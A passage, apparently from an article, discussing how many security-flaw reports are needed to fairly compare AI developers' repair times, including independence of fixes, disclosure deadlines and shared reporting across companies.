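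The formula also assumes that fixes are independent. If a developer redesigns an agent and closes 40 prompt injection reports on the same day, those 40 fixes provide little more information than one. Deadlines violate the other assumption, because the chance of a fix rises sharply just before day 90. Both problems make 191 a minimum for a fair comparison.

Developers could easily supply enough data. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, and even if outsiders reported only 1% of them, that would be 180 fixes from one company. Without developers' cooperation, the best hope is to send the same flaws to several companies through a shared system and compare how each company handles them. Fewer reports would then be enough, because a difficult flaw would tend to slow every company down. The first few dozen shared reports would help to show how much of the variation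 in repair times comes from the flaw and how much from the company, which determines how many reports are needed.
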